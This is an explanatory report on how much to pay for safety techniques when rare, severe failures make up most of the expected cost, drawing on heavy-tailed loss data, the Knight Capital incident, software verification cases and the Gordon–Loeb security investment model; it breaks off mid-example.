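# Paying for shared safety techniques when rare, severe failures make up most of the expected cost

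## What does it mean for rare failures to dominate expected cost?

A safety technique is any repeatable method that lowers the chance or the size of a failure. Software teams write tests and use type systems, which reject a program before it runs if it mixes incompatible kinds of data. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around the models. Each of these has a recurring cost, which is the staff time, computation, delay or lost usefulness that its user bears each year or at each use. A shared safety technique is one that somebody develops once and many teams or organisations then use, so the development cost arises only once, but every user bears the recurring cost.

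The benefit of a safety technique is hard to see because it consists of failures that do not happen. When failures are small and frequent, a team can count them before and after adopting the technique and learn within months whether it works. But when failures are rare and severe, most organisations will never experience one, whether or not they paid for the technique.

Economists and insurers compare the two kinds of failure by expected cost, the sum over all possible failures of each failure's probability times its loss. Engineers often use a rougher version. According to *Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook on software that contains machine learning, risk managers rank hazards by likelihood times severity, usually with labels such as "unlikely" and "very severe" rather than numbers. These labels are enough to decide which hazard to look at first, but not how much to spend on it, since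 "very unlikely" could cover both a 1-in-500 chance and a 1-in-50,000 chance, and the sums worth spending on those differ by a factor of a hundred.

In AI, the recurring cost is often called the safety tax or alignment tax, meaning the extra cost or lost performance of a safe AI system compared with a less safe one. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong count developer time, extra computation and reduced performance as part of the tax. They say it can range from zero, where the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one, to a maximum, where making the system safe makes it useless. For cases in between, they credit the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two responses: developers can be willing to accept the tax, or researchers can find ways to reduce it.

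AI models learn their behaviour from training data instead of following rules written by programmers. An engineer who finds a fault in a programmed system can usually look for the faulty rule and correct it. *Safety* says that a learned model has no meaningful specification to check it against and that it may be unclear what a correct output is, and advises treating the model as an unreliable component and building safeguards into the system around it. Expected cost works the same way for both kinds of system, but the probabilities that go into it are harder to find for a learned one.

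### A worked example

Suppose a firm has 200 small failures a year that cost $5,000 each, and a 1-in-500 chance each year of a large failure that would cost $2bn. It can pay $1.5m a year for a technique that halves the chance of the large failure but has no effect on the small ones.

| | Frequency per year | Loss each time | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small failures | 200 | $5,000 | $1m |
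| Severe failure, without the technique | 1 in 500 | $2bn | $4m |
| Severe failure, with the technique | 1 in 1,000 | $2bn | $2m |

Without the technique the firm's expected cost is $5m a year, and 80% of it comes from an event that the firm will probably never see. The technique saves $2m a year in expectation and costs $1.5m, so the firm should buy it. The general rule for breaking even is:

**pay if the yearly cost < (fall in yearly probability) × (loss)**

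Here the technique lowers the probability of a $2bn loss by 0.001, so it is worth at most $2m. A technique that reduces the loss but not its probability is worth at most the probability times the reduction in the loss. The rule can be used to decide whether one technique is worth buying at a given price. Finding the best amount to spend takes further calculation, as does allowing for a firm that could not survive a $2bn loss.

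The answer is quite sensitive to the annual chance of the severe failure, which the firm does not know. Halving that chance is worth $1.5m a year only if it starts above about 1 in 667. If it is actually 1 in 1,000, the technique saves $1m a year and the firm should turn it down. Experience would do little to help the firm tell a 1-in-500 chance from a 1-in-1,000 chance. If each year's outcome is independent of the others, the firm would get through ten years without the failure 98% of the time in the first case and 99% of the time in the second.

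Now suppose the firm buys the technique, and ten years later a manager reviews the accounts. She finds $1m a year in losses, all from small failures, and $1.5m a year spent on a technique that has not reduced them. If she judges by that record, she will cut the technique. There is a 98% chance that over the next ten years the firm will save $15m and have no severe failure. The wrong decision will therefore very probably look right, even if everyone involved is competent and honest.

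In the other 2% of cases, the record overstates the expected cost. A single $2bn failure within ten years raises the average recorded loss to $201m a year, about forty times the true expected cost of $5m. A ten-year record therefore gives either a fifth of the right value or at least forty times it. The firm would have to operate for about 347 years before it was more likely than not to have had the failure at least once. Getting evidence sooner requires pooling the experience of many firms, as the studies of nuclear and cyber losses below do.

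### Heavy tails

The example has only two sizes of failure, but real losses come in all sizes. A heavy tail is a distribution of losses in which a few very large events account for much of the total. The standard mathematical model is the power law, which Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, review for finance and insurance. In its simplest form, the chance that a loss exceeds some size *x* is

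P(loss > *x*) = (*θ* / *x*)^*α*, for *x* above a minimum size *θ*.

The exponent *α* determines whether large or small losses contribute more to expected cost. Losses ten times larger are 10^*α* times rarer. If *α* is 2, they are a hundred times rarer, so they add only a tenth as much to expected cost, and small losses matter most. If *α* is 1, they are ten times rarer and add the same amount. If *α* is below 1, they add more, and large losses matter most. At an *α* of 0.55, losses ten times larger are only about 3.5 times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds about 2.8 times as much expected cost as the one before.

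When *α* is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit and the expected cost is infinite. An old example is the St Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each prize, however unlikely, adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

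No real loss can be infinite, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but defend these models because they fit many sets of loss data better than alternatives with lighter tails, and because imposing a ceiling can give results that vary with the ceiling or mislead. Whether or not anything is infinite, the average of losses with a tail this heavy keeps jumping whenever a new largest event arrives, rather than settling down as observations accumulate, as it would with ordinary data. Even a long record is therefore a poor guide to the expected cost.

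The examples they collect include earthquake losses, with exponents from 0.6 to 1.5, banks' operational losses, from 0.7 to 1.2, and nuclear accidents and cyber losses, both between 0.6 and 0.7. They chose these examples to illustrate infinite-mean models, so the list doesn't show how common such tails are among losses in general.

### Nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, searched historical archives, utility filings and regulators' reports and found 216 accidents and incidents across the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mills to waste stores, between 1952 and 2014. They estimated the dollar cost of each, counting destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, fines and insurance claims, plus $6m per death. Of the 216 events, 104 cost at least $20m. The ten costliest make up about 94% of the total cost, and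 Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) alone make up 84%. Hakner (2016), in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, lists Chernobyl at $259bn, Fukushima at $166bn, and the next costliest, a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan, at $15.5bn.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates an exponent of 0.5 to 0.6 for accidents since Three Mile Island in 1979. It puts the current rate of events above $20m at roughly 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide. At that rate, the owner of a single reactor would wait about 330 years, on average, for an event of even $20m, so the reactor's own history contains almost no information about the accidents that make up most of the cost.

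Their results also suggest that a falling number of failures can be a bad measure of safety. After Three Mile Island, the median cost of an event fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the extremely heavy tail appeared in the same period. *Safety* illustrates a known way this can happen with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but they also let the pressure climb higher before it does, so the explosion is worse. A relief valve would prevent the dangerous pressure. It is much less certain that reactors followed the same pattern as the tank with thicker walls. Operators may have begun to report more small events, which would lower the median by itself, and the evidence for the heavy tail comes from a handful of accidents.

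The "dragon kings" of the title are events larger than even the fitted power law would predict, perhaps because an accident runs out of control past a certain point. In a preprint of the paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) found fair statistical support for a separate class of such events in the amounts of radiation released (p = 0.04) and weaker support in the costs (p around 0.1).

The preprint also allows a comparison of two estimates of the same accident. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues put the cost of Chernobyl at $32bn, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of all damage. The later estimate for Chernobyl is eight times as high, and this revision adds roughly four fifths of the earlier total for all accidents. A few accidents account for most of the cost under either estimate, but the total is very different.

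The expected cost depends just as much on the worst accident one thinks possible. With an exponent below 1, the expected loss is finite only if losses have a ceiling, and Wheatley and colleagues tried several. If nothing can be worse than Fukushima, their two models of the tail give an expected loss of $1.4bn or $1.5bn per event, which is also about the loss per year. If the ceiling is ten times higher, the figures become $4.0bn and $5.4bn, and if it is a hundred times higher, $11bn and $20bn. They saw no sign in the data of losses clustering near a maximum, so the record is little help in choosing among these ceilings.

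### Cyber losses

Losses from computer crime show a similar pattern. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008, measuring each by the number of identities stolen. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The largest case, at the retail group TJX, probably exposed more than 90 million identities. The pattern was the same for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions, and it did not change as the number of incidents rose sharply and then levelled off.

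Maillart and Sornette point out that even if incidents arrive at a constant rate, the total number of stolen identities grows faster than linearly with time, roughly as time to the power 1.4, because a longer period is more likely to include an enormous incident. The average incident therefore seems to get worse over the years even though the underlying danger hasn't changed.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) uses much newer data, from insurance claims. The researchers used a language model to identify more than 150 events between 2020 and 2024 that each hit at least two organisations, and measured each event's size by a weighted count of victims. Their power-law exponent is 0.74, which makes an event ten times larger about 5.5 times rarer. The power law passes their plausibility test, but so do other distributions. The lognormal,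 in which extreme events become rare faster, fits slightly better on average, though the data cannot distinguish between the two.

Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. With it, they estimate that an event a hundred times the size of the largest in their data, with a loss of perhaps $200bn, would happen once in 206 years. When they repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the standard deviation of that waiting time was 621 years, three times the estimate. Using such an estimate in the break-even rule would make the result uncertain too.

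Counts of victims and identities are only proxies for financial loss. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses dollar losses from a commercial database of more than 132,000 cyber events, only 3,792 of which had both a recorded loss and enough detail about the company. Malicious data breaches cost $21m on average, but the median was $0.5m, about one-fortieth of the mean.

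Leaving the most extreme losses out of the estimate of the tail reduced the calculated premium that a company worth $1bn should be willing to pay for insurance. The reduction was up to 86% in finance and insurance, up to 93% in administrative and support services, and more than 99% in the information sector, professional services and public administration.

Peters and colleagues had good reason to leave those losses out, because recorded losses of a billion dollars or more tend to be rounded and vague, and companies may never pay them in full. But these records also contain most of the information about the tail, so excluding them can distort the estimate. A disagreement of this size would reverse the decision in the worked example. If the $4m expected cost of the severe failure fell by 86%, a technique that costs $1.5m and halves what is left would save only $0.28m a year.

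## What does software engineering show about paying to prevent failures?

A software firm can decide how much to spend on prevention by looking for defects until finding the next one costs more than letting users find it, without calculating an expected cost. David MacIver, who wrote the testing tool Hypothesis, defends this as the only commercially sensible practice in his essay *The Economics of Software Correctness*. Engineers know how to write software that is very nearly correct, and NASA does it, but most buyers will not pay or wait for it.

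Users find many bugs because there are so many users, but MacIver points out that relying on them is expensive. Their reports are often vague and take up developers' and support staff's time. Some users give up on the product instead of reporting a bug, and attackers exploit bugs without reporting them. A firm should therefore find some bugs itself, and it makes the most money if it keeps looking until the next bug would cost as much to find as to leave in the product.

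Suppose each bug that reaches users costs a firm $3,000 in support, repairs and lost customers. The firm should keep testing while the next bug costs less than $3,000 to find, and then release the product. This works well when losses are small and frequent, because the firm can calculate the average cost of a bug from its own accounts, and testing slightly too much or too little doesn't cost it much.

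Now suppose that one bug in 10,000 causes a loss of $460m. The average cost of a bug rises to about $49,000, so the firm should keep testing until the next bug would cost that much to find, sixteen times the earlier limit. But a firm that has released 500 bugs has a 95% chance of never having had the large loss. In that case, the average loss per bug in its accounts is still $3,000, and it will stop testing much too early. A firm with less than $460m in capital would also not survive the large loss, so it could not spread it over the other 9,999 bugs.

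MacIver makes an exception for spacecraft, aircraft and medical equipment, where a bug can kill people or destroy billions of dollars' worth of work. Firms in other industries can also face a ruinous bug, and may not realise it beforehand.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order-routing software lost it more than $460m in about 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, set out what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

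Knight had changed its router so that customers could take part in a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012, a technician copying the new code to Knight's eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

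When the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold what the customer wanted, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. While trying to stop the fault, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

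The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" could have prevented the loss. If a second technician's time costs $100 per release and the firm makes 500 releases a year, the check costs $50,000 a year. By the break-even rule, it is worth paying for if it lowers the yearly chance of a $460m loss by more than about 1 in 9,200.

The check looks more clearly worth paying for in hindsight than it would have beforehand, because a firm could add hundreds of other cheap checks and cannot know which one it will need. An automatic limit on losses partly avoids this problem because it works whatever causes the fault. Knight had set a $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders.

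Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5m because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. It corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but the SEC found that it did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The next loss was about sixty times larger. By the time the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12m to settle the case, Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

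### Do defects cost more to fix later?

Advocates of prevention in software often argue from the cost of repair rather than the cost of failure. They say a defect becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system, because later work builds on it. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this claim to the engineer Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related works.

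One of Boehm's charts shows the effort needed to fix a requirements mistake rising 40-fold by the time users test the product. Another shows a 100-fold rise before delivery for large projects and a flatter curve for small ones. The figures came from IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s, and nobody published the individual data points. Menzies and colleagues checked nine "studies" of the effect cited in a later table and found that only Boehm's book had real project data behind it. Several of the others were invented examples.

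They then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their time in minutes and recorded the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect. The median coding defect took 10 minutes to fix in code review and 16 minutes in acceptance testing, the last stage before delivery. For mistakes in the requirements, the median was 13 minutes in the first review and 24 minutes in system testing. The largest increase was threefold, for planning mistakes that developers didn't fix until they tested individual units of code, and it was the only statistically significant increase.

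These results are strong evidence against a general law that delay multiplies the cost of repair by 40 or 100, but they don't rule out a large effect in some projects. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, and all the teams used the same disciplined process with regular reviews. The data end at delivery, so they contain no defects that customers found. Menzies and colleagues mention that engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that fixing a defect after delivery in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as fixing it early, although neither company supplied the underlying data.

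The study is also harder to apply to rare, severe failures because it compares medians and 90th percentiles, which aren't sensitive to the rarest cases. If one defect in a thousand took a thousand times as long to fix as each of the others, the average would about double, but the median and 90th percentile would stay the same.

Repairing the defect is a small part of the cost of a severe failure. Knight could have repaired its fault by copying some code to one server. The case for prevention therefore depends much more on the damage a defect can do than on how much more it costs to fix later.

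### Memory-safe languages in Android

MacIver proposes improving software by making bugs cheaper to find, so that a firm can profitably find more of them. Memory-safe programming languages do this for one class of bug. In C and C++, a program can read or write memory outside the area it is supposed to use, and attackers can exploit such errors to take over a device. Rust is a newer language whose compiler, the tool that translates source code into a form a machine can run, rejects most programs that could make these errors. Google has written a growing share of its Android operating system in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024.

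Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. Google estimates that its Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000.

The Rust estimate rests on a single bug in about 5 million lines, which Google caught before release. One bug is very little data, but even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, the true rate would be about 1.1 per million lines, some 900 times lower than for C and C++. A more serious problem is that the two bodies of code may not be comparable. People have had much longer to search the C and C++ code for vulnerabilities, and developers may have used the two languages for different kinds of tasks.

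Vander Stoep gives no figure for the cost of changing over. Google had to train developers and support another language alongside the old ones. Developers must also take special care with the roughly 4% of the Rust code in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow some operations that the compiler cannot check. But in daily work Rust seems to save time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes need about 20% fewer revisions and are in review for about 25% less time. Developers also undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

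If Rust itself causes these savings, its recurring cost is negative, and Google can justify using it without knowing the probability of a severe attack. Google did not assign tasks to languages at random, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it is more convincing because many of the same developers write in both languages. Android's results may not extend to other kinds of defect, since Menzies and colleagues cite an earlier study of 728 projects that found only a modest benefit from strongly typed languages.

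### Formal methods at Amazon Web Services

Formal methods require more work from engineers, who write a mathematical description of how a system should behave and then use software to check whether the design could ever depart from it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used these methods since 2011 (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, a set of notes on AWS's account, quotes one reason, which is that people are bad at judging how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur in systems that handle millions of requests a second.

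A fault that affects one request in a trillion occurs about every twelve days in a service that handles a million requests a second, but only about once in 3,200 years in a service that handles ten. AWS can therefore learn from experience about faults that a small firm would probably never see, and it has more reason to pay to prevent them.

Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes what the company gained over the following decade. When AWS changed its storage service S3 so that users would always read the latest version of their data, the team modelled the new design and removed several bugs early in development. Engineers also modelled a database protocol and found that it could complete a transaction in 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Proofs of correctness let engineers adopt a faster implementation of an encryption method, which could raise throughput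 by up to 94% on one type of processor. AWS benefits from these faster systems every day, whether or not the methods also prevented a severe failure.

Brooker and Desai write of "excellent returns" but do not give the costs or returns in money. They say the main obstacles are the steep learning curve and the specialised knowledge that the tools require. AWS spreads the cost by reusing the same description, first to check a design and later to check records from the running system. It uses full mathematical proof only for the most critical parts, such as the boundary between a customer's program and the machine that runs it.

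AWS also uses cheaper methods, such as deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. Amazon's retail site ran 733 of these experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. To support the practice, Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study in which 92% of catastrophic failures in distributed systems resulted from mishandled minor errors.

### The seL4 kernel and the space shuttle

The effort needed for a full proof is better documented for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, says it has 8,700 lines of C, of which the group verified 7,500. The proof is 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

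NICTA (2009), the Australian research institute where the group then worked, attributes 12 of those person-years to verifying the kernel and 10 to building general frameworks for proofs. Design and programming took most of the rest. It estimates that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years, while conventional engineering of a similar kernel would take 4 to 6. Testing had found 16 bugs, and verification found 460, of which 160 were in the C code and the others in the design and the specification. NICTA does not separate minor bugs from those that could have caused a severe failure.

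NICTA estimated that the project cost $6m, or about $690 per line of C. Conventional high-level security certification cost around $1,000 a line at the time, so the proof was cheap for high-assurance software. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a later post from the same group, puts the cost at two to three times that of ordinary low-assurance software. All these estimates come from people who developed the method.

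The original proof did not cover the assembly code or the code that starts the machine, and it relied on assumptions about the compiler. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes how the team extended the proof to the compiled program. Since 2009, the team has also had to update the proof whenever it added a feature or sped up the verified code, and it has found the cost of each update hard to predict.

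To make its space shuttle software reliable, NASA paid mainly for skilled labour, year after year. The available cost figures are second-hand. *Writing the Right Stuff, in the 21st Century*, a blog post based largely on a 1996 magazine article, gives the software group's budget as $35m a year for a program of about 424,400 lines, or roughly $82 per line each year. The post's own rough estimate for the first 21 years is $1,650 a line. About a third of the work took place before anybody wrote code, and the specification for one change of 6,366 lines was 2,500 pages long.

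Whether this was worth paying depends on how much a failure would have cost. If a software failure would have cost $3bn, the full $35m would have broken even if it lowered the yearly chance of failure by about 1.2 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because NASA would have had to pay something even for unreliable software. Few commercial products risk a loss as large as $3bn.

In the LessWrong discussion *Learning to get things right first time*, owencb (2015) imagined a method that halves the number of bugs but slows programmers to 5% of their normal speed. Such a method might have no commercial use, but owencb thought it could still be worth developing for systems that have to work on the first attempt.

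The four cases differ in how much of the cost recurs:

| Technique | Mainly paid once | Recurring cost | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust in Android | Training and support for a new language | Care with "unsafe" code, apparently outweighed by faster reviews and fewer reversals | Far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line |
| Formal methods at AWS | Learning the tools and writing the first models | Keeping the models in line with the systems | Fewer design bugs and faster systems |
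| Proof of seL4 | 10 person-years on frameworks and 12 on the first proof | Updating the proof when the verified code changes | 460 bugs found before or beyond testing |
| Shuttle software process | Initial development | Most of a budget of $35m a year | Very few errors in flight software |

The next team that uses NICTA's proof frameworks does not have to repeat those 10 person-years of work. Sharing does much less to reduce a recurring cost like NASA's, which came from people reviewing one particular program.

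### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use an error budget to decide how much unreliability to accept. They agree on a target with a service's managers, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, about 130 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Developers can keep releasing new features while some of the budget is left. Once outages have used it up, they hold back new releases and work on reliability until the service meets its target again.

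An error budget is based on the same reasoning as MacIver's rule. Perfect reliability would cost more than it is worth to users, so the firm chooses a tolerable rate of failure and puts the remaining effort into improving the product. This makes sense when each minute of downtime costs about as much as any other, because total downtime is then a good measure of total loss.

Total downtime is a poor measure of catastrophic failures. Knight's router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, a third of the quarterly budget in the example, and it kept running throughout, so a measure of downtime would have shown no failure. Counting mishandled orders would not have helped much either. The fault affected 212 customer orders, probably a tiny share of the total for a router that carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Security failures can also leave a service running normally. One example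 is Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from servers.

A good record can be misleading even about downtime. Brooker and Desai describe metastable failures, in which a brief overload leaves a system unable to recover by itself. For example, users' programs keep retrying their failed requests, which keeps the system overloaded after the original cause has gone. A service can stay within its allowed downtime for years, with only short interruptions, and then have an outage that lasts until engineers cut the load drastically.

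A firm can still use an error budget for everyday faults, but it needs separate protection against losses it could not survive. A trading firm, for example, could automatically stop new orders when its total position reaches a limit. That limit would be based on how much the firm can afford to lose, and would apply however much of the error budget is left.

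## How much is it worth paying to lower a small chance of a large loss?

A firm can use the break-even rule to decide whether one technique is worth buying at a fixed price. Often it can also choose how much safety to buy, such as one code reviewer or ten, or an hour of testing or a week. Firms normally take the cheapest and most effective measures first, so each further dollar lowers the expected loss by less. MacIver's rule for bugs then applies to safety spending in general, so the firm should keep spending only as long as another dollar lowers its expected loss by more than a dollar.

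If *z* is the amount spent and *E*(*z*) is the expected loss that remains, the firm wants the smallest possible total, *z* + *E*(*z*). At the minimum, a tiny change in *z* makes no difference to the total, which gives the marginal rule:

**−*E*′(*z*) = 1**

Here *E*′(*z*) is the rate at which the expected loss changes as spending rises. Suppose the expected loss is $4m a year, and spending *z* million dollars reduces it to 4/(*z* + 1) million.

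| Spending | Expected loss that remains | Total | Saving from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4m | $4m | $4.00 |
| $0.5m | $2.67m | $3.17m | $1.78 |
| $1m | $2m | $3m | $1.00 |
| $2m | $1.33m | $3.33m | $0.44 |
| $3m | $1m | $4m | $0.25 |

The best amount is $1m, which brings the total down from $4m to $3m. A budget of $2m would still pass the break-even test, because it removes $2.67m of expected loss. But the second million removes only $0.67m, so the firm would do better to keep it.

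### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied the marginal rule to a firm protecting a set of information, such as a list of customers. Their model has become a standard reference in the economics of computer security. It uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *λ* | The loss if a breach happens |
| *t* | The probability that somebody attempts an attack |
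| *v* | The vulnerability, or the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more |
| *L* | *tλ*, so that *vL* is the expected loss before any new spending |
| *z* | The new spending |
| *S*(*z*, *v*) | The probability that an attempt succeeds after the firm has spent *z* |

The firm chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit, [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that the probability approaches zero without ever reaching it. They then work through two classes of breach function:

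Class I: *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*, with *α* > 0 and *β* ≥ 1

Class II: *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1), with *α* > 0

The constants *α* and *β* measure how much protection a dollar buys. The case in the table above belongs to class I, with *vL* = $4m, *β* = 1 and *α* = 1 per million dollars. For this class, the best amount to spend is [(*βαvL*)^(1/(*β*+1)) − 1] / *α*, which comes to √4 − 1, or $1m. If the expected loss quadrupled to $16m, the best amount would only triple, to $3m. If the expected loss were $1m or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar.

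In class II, spending has little effect on information that is almost certain to leak. With *α* = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, protection is worth buying only if the vulnerability is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many employees and business contacts know about the sale that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

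In both classes, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *vL*. For most values of the constants, it is much less. When *β* = 1, the share can't exceed 25%, the share in the worked case.

The number 1/*e* is easiest to derive if each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. After spending *z*, the expected loss is then *E*·exp(−*kz*), where *E* is its starting value and *k* measures how effective spending is. The marginal rule gives *z* = ln(*kE*)/*k*. As a share of *E*, this is ln(*x*)/*x*, where *x* = *kE*, which peaks at 1/*e* when *x* = *e*. The share is lower when *k* is small, because spending achieves too little to justify much of it, and when *k* is large, because a small amount removes nearly all the risk. At the peak, the firm spends 37% of its original expected loss, still bears another 37%, and gains the remaining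 26%.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the 37% limit holds for every log-convex breach function, meaning one where each dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov proved this independently.

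Lelarge also gives a reason to expect this shape. If one safeguard stops half of all attacks and an independent one stops two thirds, only a sixth get past both. A firm that buys the best-value safeguards first gets a smaller percentage reduction in successful attacks from each later dollar. The argument assumes that the safeguards are independent and that a firm can buy a fraction of one.

### When the best spending is more than 37%

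Gordon and Loeb left open whether their limit applied to every function that meets their conditions. Willemson (2006) showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. He considered a threat that a firm can remove completely by spending *b*. If the firm spends a smaller amount *z*, the probability of a breach is *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, and once spending reaches *b*, the probability is zero.

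If *k* = 2 and both *b* and the expected loss are $4m, spending $2m leaves an expected loss of $1m, for a total of $3m. This is the lowest possible total, the same as in the earlier case, but the firm has to spend twice as much to reach it. The best spending is now 50% of the expected loss.

Under Gordon and Loeb's original conditions, the best amount to spend can be as close to 50% of the expected loss as one likes. Willemson shows this by keeping *k* just above 2 and changing the curve beyond the best amount so that the risk never quite reaches zero. If he also drops the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, which he considers unnecessary, *k* can approach 1 and the best share approaches 100%. The curve is then almost a straight line, and each dollar saves slightly more than a dollar until the threat is gone. The firm should therefore pay nearly its whole expected loss to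 remove the threat, though it gains almost nothing by doing so.

In Willemson's examples, each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The conditions of Lelarge's proof rule this out, and Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accept that the 37% rule can fail when those conditions aren't met. This could happen in practice when a hazard has a few known causes and a firm can eliminate all of them.

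The limit can also fail for techniques that a firm must buy whole. In the example at the start of this report, the technique cost $1.5m a year and halved a severe failure's expected cost of $4m. It was worth buying even though its price was 37.5% of the expected cost, just over the supposed maximum. Gordon and Loeb recognise this exception, since they assume that new spending involves no fixed cost.

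Rules with several fixed levels cause a similar difficulty. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the model to a planned Japanese scheme that rates firms' security from three to five stars. A firm gains customers only when it reaches the next star, so it compares a few options instead of adjusting its budget gradually. In the paper's simulations, generous subsidies for the lowest rating could leave firms stuck there.

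Willemson's more basic criticism is that nobody has shown that any real system follows either of Gordon and Loeb's curves. The 37% limit follows from the shape of the curve, so a firm can't use it to judge whether its budget is too large. The firm would need to estimate how much its next dollar of spending would reduce its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses from their model. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about expected value and so treats a certain loss of $50,000 the same as a 50% chance of losing $100,000. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic for very large losses, and that a more cautious firm would spend more.

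### Self-protection, self-insurance and market insurance

For a cautious firm, it matters how a technique lowers the expected loss. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three methods in 1972. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss. Knight Capital could have done this by having a second technician check each release. Self-insurance lowers the size of a loss if it happens, as an automatic limit on Knight's trading position would have done. With market insurance, the firm pays a premium and somebody else covers the loss.

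For a risk-neutral firm, halving the probability of a loss is worth exactly as much as halving its size. A risk-averse firm will reliably pay more than a risk-neutral one to reduce the size of a loss (self-insurance), but not always to reduce its probability (self-protection). Self-protection costs money whether or not it works, so if the loss happens anyway, the firm has also lost the price of the technique when it can least afford to.

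Suppose the owner of a business has $10m and faces a 1% chance of losing all but $50,000 of it. A technique that halves this chance lowers her expected loss by $49,750, and that is also its price. A risk-neutral owner would be indifferent. Now suppose she is risk-averse and dislikes every halving of her wealth equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. There are three possible outcomes:

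- In 0.5% of cases the technique prevents the loss, and she has about 200 times as much money as she would have had without it.
- In another 0.5% of cases the loss happens anyway. She is left with $250 instead of $50,000, which is a 200th as much.
- In the other 99% of cases there would have been no loss, and she has spent $49,750 for nothing.

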